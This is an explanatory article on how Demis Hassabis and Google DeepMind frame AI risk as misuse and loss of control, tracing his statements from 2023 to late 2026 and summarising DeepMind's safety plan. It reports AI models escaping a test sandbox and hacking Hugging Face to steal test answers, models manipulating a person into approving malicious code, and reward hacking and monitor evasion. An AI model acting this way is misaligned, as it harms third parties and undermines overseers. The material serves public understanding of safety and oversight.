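# Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind on the Two Risks of AI: Misuse and Loss of Control

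## Who is Demis Hassabis, and which two risks does he name?

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026, for most of that time as part of Google. He shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Today he chairs the laboratory, now named Google DeepMind, and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. For several years he has told interviewers that he has much the same two worries about advanced AI: people with bad intentions may use it to do harm, and humans may lose control of AI systems that act increasingly on their own.

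Hassabis came to AI through games and neuroscience. Born in London in 1976, he was a chess prodigy as a child and coded the video game Theme Park at 17. The Royal Society's profile, *Sir Demis Hassabis CBE FREng FRS*, lists a computer science degree from Cambridge, a games company he founded called Elixir Studios, and a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience from University College London. He co-founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who now heads Microsoft AI, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. His goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. He later recalled that many people in 2010 considered this science fiction.

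DeepMind became known for two programs, AlphaGo and AlphaFold2. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go. AlphaFold2, which Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. Researchers have used it to predict the structure of virtually all known proteins, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Demis Hassabis*, and Hassabis received a quarter of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Drug research is among its main uses, and Hassabis regularly cites curing disease as the best reason to build AI.

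### How DeepMind became part of Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for around $650 million, according to Reuters reporter Kenrick Cai in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. Hassabis continued to run the lab from London. Google already had another AI group, Google Brain, which the engineer Jeff Dean had co-founded in the United States in 2011. The two groups worked separately for nine years.

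The rival company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, which led Google to end that arrangement. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, merged the groups into Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. In their announcement, *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis promised that the combined team would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly" and also speed up progress. The press focused on the speed, and *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind.

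Hassabis's own tone shifted in those months. In November 2022 he had told the TIME journalist Billy Perrigo, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." Five months later, in his memo to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), he wrote that building AI safely required the lab "to work with greater speed" and to simplify how it made decisions. The two statements are compatible, since one can hurry without being reckless, but from 2023 on he was responsible for commercial products as well as research. The main product is Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot and the AI features in its search engine. By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users.

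### The change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair. He also became chief scientist at Alphabet, a new post, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer and a colleague of 13 years, took over running the lab. He is a senior vice president and reports to Pichai. Nobody succeeded Hassabis as chief executive.

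The company explained that AGI was near and deserved his full attention. In a message to staff, published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time "to focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote in his own message, published in the same post, that the two had long discussed such a role. An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai that Hassabis would work on research and strategy on AGI's effects on society and would have few direct reports.

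Reporters gave other reasons. The flagship model Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its planned June launch and was still unreleased, and several senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic, Google's main rivals. Dean and three other prominent engineers left on the same day to found their own company. Cai also cited earlier Reuters reporting in which former colleagues said Hassabis often put science ahead of revenue, a charge his allies inside Google rejected. A source told Cai that leaders of Google's cloud business, which sells AI to other companies, welcomed Kavukcuoglu's promotion. Google did not attribute the change to late models, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), and a spokesperson said Dean's exit had nothing to do with it.

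Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, that he was not pushed to step back. They said he had been handing work on Gemini to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year and found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. But three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and that the lab was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

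These insiders all spoke anonymously, so their accounts are hard to check, but they are largely compatible. A handover that began in 2025 cannot have been a response to a model that was behind schedule in June 2026, although the delay may well have determined the timing. Hassabis's authority has certainly changed. Until August 2026, he was warning about AI while also being, at least formally, in charge of building Google's most capable models. Since then he has advised the people who build them.

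### The two risks

Hassabis gave perhaps his clearest statement of the two risks in an April 2025 interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. When Perrigo asked him for the worst case, Hassabis described the two issues that worried him most, which he called the "two main buckets of risk".

One risk is misuse. AI is a dual-purpose technology, Hassabis said, and "would-be bad actors can repurpose that technology for potentially harmful ends". He had in mind actors ranging from individuals to rogue nations. He called it "a really hard conundrum" to give good actors access so that they can cure terrible diseases, while keeping the same technology from everyone who would abuse it. When Perrigo pressed him for something more concrete, he said that a system built to find cures could find toxins instead. Both tasks require much the same knowledge, so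 a developer cannot simply leave it out of the model.

The other risk is what he called "AGI risk itself", which comes from the technology becoming more autonomous. He asked how people can stay in charge of such systems, understand what they are doing, and set guardrails that the systems cannot move. The guardrails are the hardest part, because he expects very capable systems to improve themselves, and a safeguard that works on this year's model may fail on a successor which that model helped to design.

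Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. If engineers learned to build an AI system that always did exactly what its user wanted, loss of control would be much less of a worry, but the system would also do what a terrorist wanted if he had access to it. Ensuring that only trustworthy people could ever use AI would deal with misuse, but those people could still lose control of what they had built.

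Hassabis was less definite about how likely any of this is. Asked whether AI systems would by default seek power and deceive people, he said that "the risks are unknown" and noted that eminent researchers disagree. He saw some evidence that control may prove easier than the most pessimistic people had thought, but he still considered the risk significant. He concluded that researchers should measure the danger before the systems arrive, because a mistake with such a powerful technology might be very hard to correct. His argument does not depend on any particular estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but it does assume that there is enough time to do the research, and he put AGI at perhaps five to ten years away.

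### What the terms mean

Misuse is when a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. An everyday example is fraud, such as when a swindler uses a chatbot to write messages that seem to come from a bank. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-initiated assessment by more than 100 independent experts, treats scams, fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content as well documented, though systematic figures on how common they are remain scarce.

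Loss of control is harm done by an AI system acting in ways its developers and users did not intend and cannot readily stop. Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps with little human direction, to remove duplicate files from a computer. The agent deletes the originals and the backups too, faster than the owner can step in. This is loss of control on a small scale, and the owner can still switch the computer off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for more serious cases, in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The report concluded that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this, but it relied on evidence published before December 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it assessed.

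Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its developers intended, is one cause of loss of control. The agent in the example was misaligned if its training had taught it to produce a tidy folder at any cost, but it only made an error if it mistook originals for copies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at DeepMind (2025), describes a subtler case in which a system gives confident answers that pass human checking, even though it has information that they are wrong.

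AGI has no agreed definition, and forecasts of when it will arrive depend on which one is used. Hassabis's test is whether an AI system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. He would also want the system to pose a mathematical problem worth solving, not just solve a famous one. Shah and colleagues plan for a lower threshold, a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could well reach that level and still fail Hassabis's test, so DeepMind's safety work has to be ready before AGI in his sense exists.

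A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Open-weight models matter most for misuse because their developers cannot recall them, users can strip out the safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors what happens on a private machine. Hassabis, who used the looser term "open source", told Perrigo that once a model is open "the whole world can use it for anything". Google is itself a large publisher of open-weight models, under the name Gemma, and Pichai said in August 2026 that they had been downloaded more than 900 million times.

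### Why his choice of risks matters

Governments have organised their work around the same two risks. The United Kingdom held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, lists misuse and loss of control as the risks for the summit to address, and leaves misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and national policy. The countries present agreed that substantial risks might arise from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", according to a UK Government press release. Many people in the field shared this way of dividing the risks, so its use at the summit does not show that it came from Hassabis. However, British officials did hold discussions with leading AI companies before the summit, and the agenda affected which risks received ministers'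 attention.

Officials also depend on people like him for information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers have incentives to keep important information private, and that governments must often act before good evidence exists. The head of a leading lab sees unreleased models and internal test results that few officials or voters will see. This makes his account of the risks influential and hard for outsiders to check. His account also favours certain remedies. Someone who fears misuse above all will want to restrict access to powerful models, which would burden developers who give models away more than those who sell access to them.

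The list of risks can also affect what a lab leader spends time on. In the same interview, Perrigo asked Hassabis about jobs, inequality and the future of democracy, none of which was included in the two risks. Hassabis thought AI could make energy and other resources so abundant that much of the conflict over them would fade. He said he had not spent a lot of time on how the wealth would reach people without work, "although probably I increasingly should". Sixteen months later, the effects of AGI on society became part of his job.

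## How has he described the two risks since 2023, and what has changed?

In 2023 Hassabis listed three categories of AI risk and called them "equally important": misuse, loss of control, and near-term harm such as deepfakes and bias. Since 2024 he has usually named only misuse and loss of control. His examples have become more specific over the same period, and he now expects serious trouble much sooner.

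The table lists only some of his statements. Words in quotation marks are his own, and the rest is paraphrase, in several cases by the reporter who covered the event.

| Date | Venue | Misuse | Loss of control | Examples | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Public statements | One of three "equally important" categories | Another of the three | Deepfakes and bias, under near-term harms | International oversight, starting with a scientific body like the IPCC |
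| 2024 | Google DeepMind's podcast | "bad uses by bad individuals or nations" | The AI itself "going off the rails" | An open model that nobody can recall; a system that deceives its testers | Release in stages; keep open models behind the frontier; test for deception |
| April 2025 | TIME | "would-be bad actors" repurposing the technology | "AGI risk itself" | A system built to find cures that finds toxins | Research to measure the danger in advance |
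| June 2025 | CNN, at SXSW London | "A bad actor could repurpose those same technologies for a harmful end" | Too few guardrails on autonomous models | None given | Restrict bad actors' access; an international agreement |
| December 2025 | Axios summit, San Francisco | Cyberattacks, "probably almost already happening now" | A "non-zero" chance that systems escape their guardrails | Energy and water systems | Stronger cyber defence |
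| February 2026 | Bloomberg, at the Delhi summit | Bad actors repurposing beneficial technologies | Systems "doing things that maybe we didn't intend" | None given | "minimum standards" across borders |
| October 2026 | International AI Summit, Dublin | None reported | "early warning shots" | That year's hacking incidents by AI agents | Offline testing; flexible certification; an international body |

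### From three categories to two

The shorter list still covers most deepfakes, because someone who makes a fake video usually means to deceive or humiliate somebody, which counts as misuse. The main thing it leaves out is bias. If a recruitment model marks down applications from women, that isn't misuse if nobody intended it, and it isn't loss of control because the employer can switch the model off once someone notices.

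Hassabis may not have changed his mind about bias. Interviewers tend to ask him what worries him most, and a short answer will leave out risks he considers real but smaller. Governments made a similar choice when they set the agenda of the Bletchley Park summit. Still, his later interviews don't show that he once gave all three categories equal weight.

He described the two risks in 2024 on Google DeepMind's own podcast, telling its presenter, the mathematician Hannah Fry, that human misuse and an AI system going wrong by itself need different solutions. He did not list the solutions at that point, but they come up elsewhere in the conversation.

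To limit misuse, he proposed controlling access. He argued that a company that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off a user who abuses it, whereas open release is "a one-way door". He thought open release was fine for now but would become dangerous in two to four years, or once systems acted more like agents. He tentatively suggested that labs openly release only models about a year behind the frontier.

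To address loss of control, Hassabis wanted better tests, first for deception, because a model that can deceive its testers makes every other result unreliable. He also said that nobody yet knew how to contain an AGI. He thought a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems where researchers can run programs they do not trust, would be enough for intermediate systems but not for one smarter than the people guarding it.

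### More specific dangers in 2025 and early 2026

Hassabis discussed jobs in June 2025, when CNN's Anna Stewart interviewed him at the SXSW festival in London. A week earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Hassabis was less worried about this than about misuse and missing guardrails, according to Eadicicco and Stewart in *Google’s DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*. He expected new and better jobs to replace some of the lost ones, as had usually happened before, but added, "We'll see if that happens this time." He also said that society would have to find a way to distribute the productivity gains. His remarks were less confident about jobs than the article's headline, which said that losing them was not among his worries.

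He wanted an international agreement on how people should use AI, but conceded this was "looking difficult" given the geopolitics at the time. He hoped the need for one would become clearer as AI became more sophisticated.

In December 2025 he was more specific about misuse. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* reported that, on stage in San Francisco, he called attacks on energy and water infrastructure the "most obvious vulnerable vector". He thought such attacks were probably almost happening already, "maybe not with very sophisticated AI yet", and gave this as one reason Google invests heavily in cybersecurity. He described the probability of systems escaping their guardrails only as "non-zero", which acknowledges some risk but could mean anything from one in a thousand to one in two.

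He discussed both risks again in February 2026, when he spoke to the BBC and Bloomberg at the AI summit in Delhi. In the Bloomberg interview, which Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation* reproduced in part, he explained loss of control by saying that systems become more useful as they become more independent, but that the same independence gives them more potential to do things their designers did not intend. If he is right, a company cannot remove this risk without making its systems less useful. He doubted that existing institutions were strong enough for what was coming, and asked for international cooperation "or maybe at least minimum standards", a smaller request than the agreement he had wanted eight months earlier.

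### The Dublin speech

By the time Hassabis spoke at Ireland's International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, AI agents had broken into the computers of several organisations. He called these incidents "early warning shots". The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) quoted him as saying that the systems "aren't that powerful yet, so the incidents aren't that major". He said the incidents could become major "next year and the next couple years" if the industry, individual companies and governments did not do more to secure the systems. The AFP report published by CR Hoy as *Presidente de Google DeepMind* (2026) gave the period as one or two years.

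He was describing what could happen without better security, not predicting that it would. This makes the warning hard to test, because he could explain either outcome in 2027 by how much extra security work was done.

The speech relied on the theory he had given in Delhi. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026), in *谷歌首席科学家警告* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported him saying that AI had entered the era of agents over the past year, and that systems that act on their own can do more useful work in the real world but also carry more risk. By October he could point to cases of what he could only predict in February.

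His most concrete proposal was that developers should probably test new models first in sandboxes without internet access. He also wanted the industry to learn from biology and the nuclear sector. Laboratories handle dangerous pathogens at graded levels of containment, and nuclear plants rely on several independent barriers, but in his reported remarks he did not specify which practices AI companies should copy. For the longer term he supported an international body, which he has proposed in several forms. He also supported a certification process "proportionate with the risks as we see it" that could change quickly with the technology. According to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026), he also said that regulation had to leave room for AI's opportunities.

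Other speakers were blunter about the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy, told reporters that global competition was so intense that no company seemed to be spending enough time and resources on testing its models. The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reported that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called 2026 a "sobering year" and said that some in the industry needed to get over their allergy to regulation. He wanted AI systems, especially those that run critical infrastructure, to have "safety brakes" that let people slow them down or shut them off. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, drawing on a Reuters report, said that Hassabis had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for restrictions on AI.

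### The incidents he meant

The best documented of the incidents is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 the company announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent had been running on OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test.

OpenAI had been measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype could exploit flaws in software. To see the most they could do, it had weakened the models' tendency to refuse such work and switched off the filters that normally block it. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages through one narrow connection, and they found a previously unknown flaw in the program that handled it. They used this flaw to move through OpenAI's research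 network until they reached a machine with internet access.

The models then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They broke into its servers, partly with stolen credentials, and took the solutions from a database. They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team separately noticed the unusual activity. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other online services. It shut down the prototype, which it said it had never meant to release.

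The damage Hugging Face disclosed at first was small, covering several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. Experts interviewed by Stokel-Walker (2026) for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* disagreed about what to call the episode. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said the agent had not gone rogue, because "it was asked to do something, and it did it" by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and said that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

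Hobbhahn's reading is better for judging Hassabis's second risk, because loss of control does not require malicious goals. The models did harm that OpenAI had not intended. People did stop them, but only after the models had reached another company's production systems, so it is debatable whether anyone could readily stop them.

It is less clear how much the case reveals about ordinary use, because OpenAI had removed safeguards that customers would normally encounter. Stephen Casper of Harvard said that the test seemed neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. But labs have to test dangerous abilities somehow, and Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that this kind of testing was "totally normal". He thought the models had changed, becoming capable enough for a failed test to reach real systems. The case also connects Hassabis's two risks, because OpenAI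 was measuring an ability that criminals might misuse, and the models used it without any criminal asking them to.

Anthropic reported similar trouble the same month, after reviewing records of its own security tests. It found three cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and entered real organisations' systems without permission. According to Liu, a model had invented an online identity and tried to manipulate a person into approving malicious code.

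Reporters often mentioned a fourth Anthropic case alongside these, although it was not a hack. Four days before the Dublin speech, the company disclosed that Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Researchers had asked the model to carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and had restricted some actions but not submitting forms. A spam filter caught the message and nothing came of it, but spam filters are not a reliable safeguard against such mistakes.

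All the cases in these reports involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Hassabis was drawing lessons from his competitors' accidents. He did so while European officials were asking the companies for information about their safety measures. His proposal for offline testing still responds directly to what happened in July, when even a narrow connection gave the models a way out.

Hassabis told Fry in 2024 that he expected sandboxes to work for intermediate systems and fail only against something smarter than people. In the July breach two years later, a model well short of his idea of AGI got out of one. The breach shows that a sandbox in daily use can be much weaker than the one researchers have in mind. It does not prove his expectation wrong in principle, because a fully disconnected environment might have held the model.

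### What he said in November and December

Hassabis does not discuss deliberate misuse in either AFP's or Liu's report of the Dublin speech, but a month later his own company reported a case of it. Google's security researchers had found a server with a hacking system that could operate without a person directing each step. It studied newly released software updates, worked out which flaws they repaired, and attacked computers whose owners had not yet installed them. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quotes Google's announcement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The server held stolen data, but Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

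John Hultquist, the Google unit's chief analyst, added that attackers were still mostly going after known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale. Hassabis had described roughly the same thing in December 2025, though the AI had since become more sophisticated.

Hassabis himself spoke mainly about science and medicine that month, in a conversation with the investor Reid Hoffman for the podcast *Masters of Scale*. He also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Sina (新浪网) wrote in the headline of *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026) that he finds this frightening. In April 2025, he had already given self-improvement as a reason to worry about guardrails.

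On 1 December, Hassabis posted on X in support of remarks on AI by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called regulation and governance very important, according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相* (2026). The post is in tension with what he reportedly told the Wall Street Journal five weeks earlier. He argued in that interview that it is a mistake to regulate something people do not yet understand, and that bad regulation does more harm than a lack of it, according to a Chinese account, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (Cheng Qian 程浅, 2026).

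The two positions are compatible if he wants rules that officials can revise quickly and opposes detailed laws that are slow to change. He told Fry much the same in 2024, when he proposed updating existing rules for fields such as health and transport, testing frontier systems, and starting to regulate more specifically in perhaps a couple of years. He has since become more definite about what he wants. In July 2026 he published an essay proposing a US standards body, though he still warns against acting too early.

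### A shorter horizon

His forecast for AGI has changed more than his description of the risks. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI was five to ten years away and would probably need one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of AlphaGo. Early in 2026 he shortened the forecast to three to five years, according to Cheng, and in October he shortened it again to two or three.

The passage of time explains only a little of this change. His December 2025 forecast implied a date between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. His October 2026 forecast implies late 2028 or late 2029, so the latest date he now gives is earlier than the earliest date he gave ten months before. Cheng reports that he still defines AGI as he did before and regards high scores on popular benchmarks as progress on narrow tasks, so a lower standard does not explain the earlier dates.

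He also now expects the danger from agents sooner. In 2024 he told Fry that agents might be the riskiest systems in five years' time. The break-ins of July 2026 came about two years later, and in Dublin he thought serious incidents were possible from the following year. This leaves less time for the research his case for going ahead depends on. In 2024 he said that people would have better ideas for containing an AGI when the time came, but on his current forecast they have two or three years to find them.

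Hassabis has also given more weight to AGI's economic and social effects as AGI has come closer. According to Cheng, he said in the Wall Street Journal interview that the public was unprepared for how AGI would change the distribution of wealth and people's sense of what they value. That is a stronger statement than he made in London in June 2025, when he expected new jobs to appear as they usually had. He was still talking about the effects of AGI, not returning to the near-term harms of 2023, which came from faults in existing systems.

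### Does he rank one risk above the other?

Hassabis has not consistently ranked one risk above the other. In 2023 he called his three categories equal, and in 2024 he separated misuse from loss of control without saying which was worse. The clearest sign that he worries more about one comes from the CNN interview, where Eadicicco and Stewart wrote that he was "most concerned" about misuse. But that was their phrase, and in the same interview he called both risks "important, challenging ones".

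Until 2026, Hassabis described misuse as the nearer danger, because criminals could use AI to cause harm before AGI arrived. He placed loss of control mostly in the future, when systems would be more autonomous. His remarks in December 2025 fit this pattern. He described attacks on water and energy systems as almost under way, and an escape from guardrails as possible.

The incidents of 2026 did not follow that order. By July, agents were breaking into companies without anyone's instructions, and by November, Google was reporting criminals with autonomous hacking systems. His emphasis in Dublin on agents that act unasked may therefore reflect that autumn's news more than a judgment that loss of control is the greater danger. For policy, the change in timing matters more than which risk is greater. While misuse seemed to come first, a government could deal with access to powerful models and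 leave control for later, but by Hassabis's own account of 2026, it no longer has that choice.

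## How do Google DeepMind's own safety documents treat the two risks?

Google DeepMind's documents cover both of Hassabis's risks, but they are more specific about misuse. Google has defined critical capability levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation. These are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google has only a lower threshold for misalignment, which it formalised in April 2026. But its strictest security recommendations are for models that speed up AI research, because these could bring on the other dangers faster.

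Two documents matter most. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published by Shah and colleagues in April 2025, sets out Google DeepMind's research plan. The Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024 and revised three times since, contains the company's rules for testing and releasing its models.

### Four kinds of risk, and why the plan covers two

Shah and colleagues sort AI risks by cause, because risks with the same cause tend to need the same safeguards. Misuse occurs when a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Misalignment occurs when the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake occurs when the system causes harm without realising that it will. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.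 Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

"Knowingly" is broad here. It covers a system that acts on a bias it picked up in training, and one that learned in training to regard a harmful action as good, even if the system hides nothing. By this definition, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were probably misaligned, because they knowingly entered another company's servers and OpenAI had not intended them to.

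The plan leaves out mistakes because nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards when a system makes one, so ordinary safety engineering should work about as well as it does for human error. A developer can make the system more capable, release it in stages, keep it out of extremely high-stakes situations, and add software that checks each action before the system takes it. Shah and colleagues note that standard safety practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. The comparison is reasonable for one system doing one person's job, but less reassuring for thousands of copies of the same model, which could all make the same mistake at once.

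DeepMind leaves out structural risks for a different reason. They form a much bigger category, each often needs its own remedy, and many call for norms or institutions that a single developer cannot create. The omission isn't evidence that DeepMind considers them minor, and it doesn't settle whether a list of two risks should include them.

The four areas can overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights out of the developer's computers, and Shah and colleagues would then combine the safeguards against misuse and misalignment. The plan does not match Hassabis's second risk exactly. If an agent makes an unintentional mistake too fast for anyone to stop it, people have lost control of it, but the plan does not cover mistakes.

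The plan rests on several assumptions about how AI will develop. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental reason for AI to stop improving at human ability. They find it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030 and that AI will speed up its own development by automating AI research. However, they assume that abilities will not jump suddenly without a comparable rise in computing power and research effort, which lets them test safeguards on current models and adjust them for the next ones. They leave the new dangers of superintelligence and the possible drift of a system's goals to future work. The plan only partly answers Hassabis's hardest question from April 2025, which was how to keep guardrails in place on systems that improve themselves.

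### Safeguards against misuse

DeepMind tries to prevent misuse by keeping people with bad intentions from getting enough access to dangerous abilities to cause severe harm. Its researchers first work out who might use a model to do harm, how they would do it, and what help they would need. They then test the model on tasks that stand in for those abilities. If the model does badly, they can argue that it is not capable enough to be dangerous and needs no special safeguards. That argument holds only if the tests showed the model's best performance, so Google tries to test it with the kind of tools and computing time that users might later give it.

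If the model does have dangerous abilities, developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and to keep refusing when users try to trick it. Removing the dangerous knowledge would be better, but Shah and colleagues write that this has "remained elusive technically", and it might damage legitimate uses too much.

The company can also restrict a capable model to vetted users and monitor how they use it. Automated classifiers estimate how likely an exchange is to be harmful, in some cases from the model's internal activity, and people can review the model's output. The company can then step in before a user who is trying to misuse the model gets enough help to do serious harm. Other measures protect the model's weights, its trained parameters, from theft, for instance by limiting how many people can access them without someone else's approval. Shah and colleagues also want to use AI to strengthen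 society's defences. If defenders repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure early, an attacker with a capable model will find less to exploit.

No safeguard is reliable enough alone, so DeepMind combines them and then has a red team, a group assigned to attack the safeguards, look for gaps. A real attacker may put in much more effort than any tester, so the red team gets advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. Shah and colleagues want this team to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, because the builders could overlook the same weaknesses twice. They say red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but concede that turning this into an estimate of overall risk needs more research.

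Open-weight release removes most of this protection, since vetting, monitoring and secure weights all depend on the developer keeping the model on its own servers. Refusal training stays in the model at first, but Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) acknowledges that people with access to the weights may be able to remove that too. The main protections left are the tests before release and society's defences, so an open model has to be safe in anyone's hands without the company's controls. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes Gemma, Google's open-weight family, as "lightweight", and a model with few dangerous abilities has less need of the missing safeguards.

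### Safeguards against misalignment

An AI system can come to pursue the wrong aim in at least two ways. Researchers call the first specification gaming. Developers reward a model in training for behaviour they can measure, which may differ from the behaviour they want. A coding model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to pass the tests without writing a program that works. The second, goal misgeneralisation, can happen even when the rewards are correct, because several aims may fit the same examples. A customer-service model trained only with honest customers may have learned to help customers, or simply to obey whoever is typing, and its developers would not see the difference until someone dishonest used it.

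DeepMind's first line of defence is to train a model that does not have the wrong aims. This requires good feedback, which people cannot give on work they do not understand. Shah and colleagues therefore want AI systems to help with the checking, an approach they call amplified oversight. For example, one system might look for flaws in another's answer, so that a person only has to judge whether the criticism is fair. Developers would train the model on this better feedback and look for the kinds of situations in which it still needs feedback to behave well. The method depends on the AI helpers being honest, or at least not sharing the faults of the system they check.

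The second line of defence is for cases where training has failed and nobody has noticed. DeepMind's researchers use an idea from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider. They limit which systems and data it can reach, much as a bank limits what any one employee can do, and they monitor its actions. This approach, known as AI control, does not require knowing the model's real aims. Monitoring should improve as AI does, because more capable systems can do more of it.

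However, Shah and colleagues warn that if a developer trains a model until the monitor stops flagging misbehaviour, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. The developer may therefore have to avoid training on the monitor's output, even where it would be useful, so that the monitor stays trustworthy.

*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a DeepMind paper, describes tests of two abilities that the researchers believe a model would need for scheming, which means knowingly and deceptively pursuing an aim that its developer does not share. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use facts about the setting in which the model is running, and stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. The researchers argue that a model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully in real use, and they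 made this argument for the latest Gemini models at the time. According to MIT's AI Agent Index, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed neither of the thresholds that Google then used for such abilities.

Like the argument from weak results on dangerous tasks, this one relies on the model's inability, so it works only while the model fails the tests. Once the model passes, its developer has to show that it is not inclined to scheme, or that the controls would hold if it did. Both are harder to establish, since a model that understands its situation may behave well only because it has recognised a test.

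Several safeguards, such as access limits and monitoring, can stop either a malicious user or a misaligned model. But progress on one risk can make the other worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment need not do so in principle. DeepMind's definitions avoid part of this problem because Shah and colleagues measure both risks against the developer's intent. A well-aligned model would therefore refuse to help a terrorist if its developer wanted it to refuse. The definitions do not cover a developer that itself intends harm.

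### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

To set a critical capability level, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels, which are lower and concern harm that would be significant but not severe. The table gives all the levels in version 3.1, the current version of Google's framework. The security recommendations follow a scale from the research organisation RAND. Higher levels on the scale are meant to stop better-equipped attackers from stealing the model's weights. Google added level 2+ to the scale, with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

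| Area | Type of level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Tracked | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm | Case by case |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Critical | Help the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
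| Cyberattacks | Critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Critical | Change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
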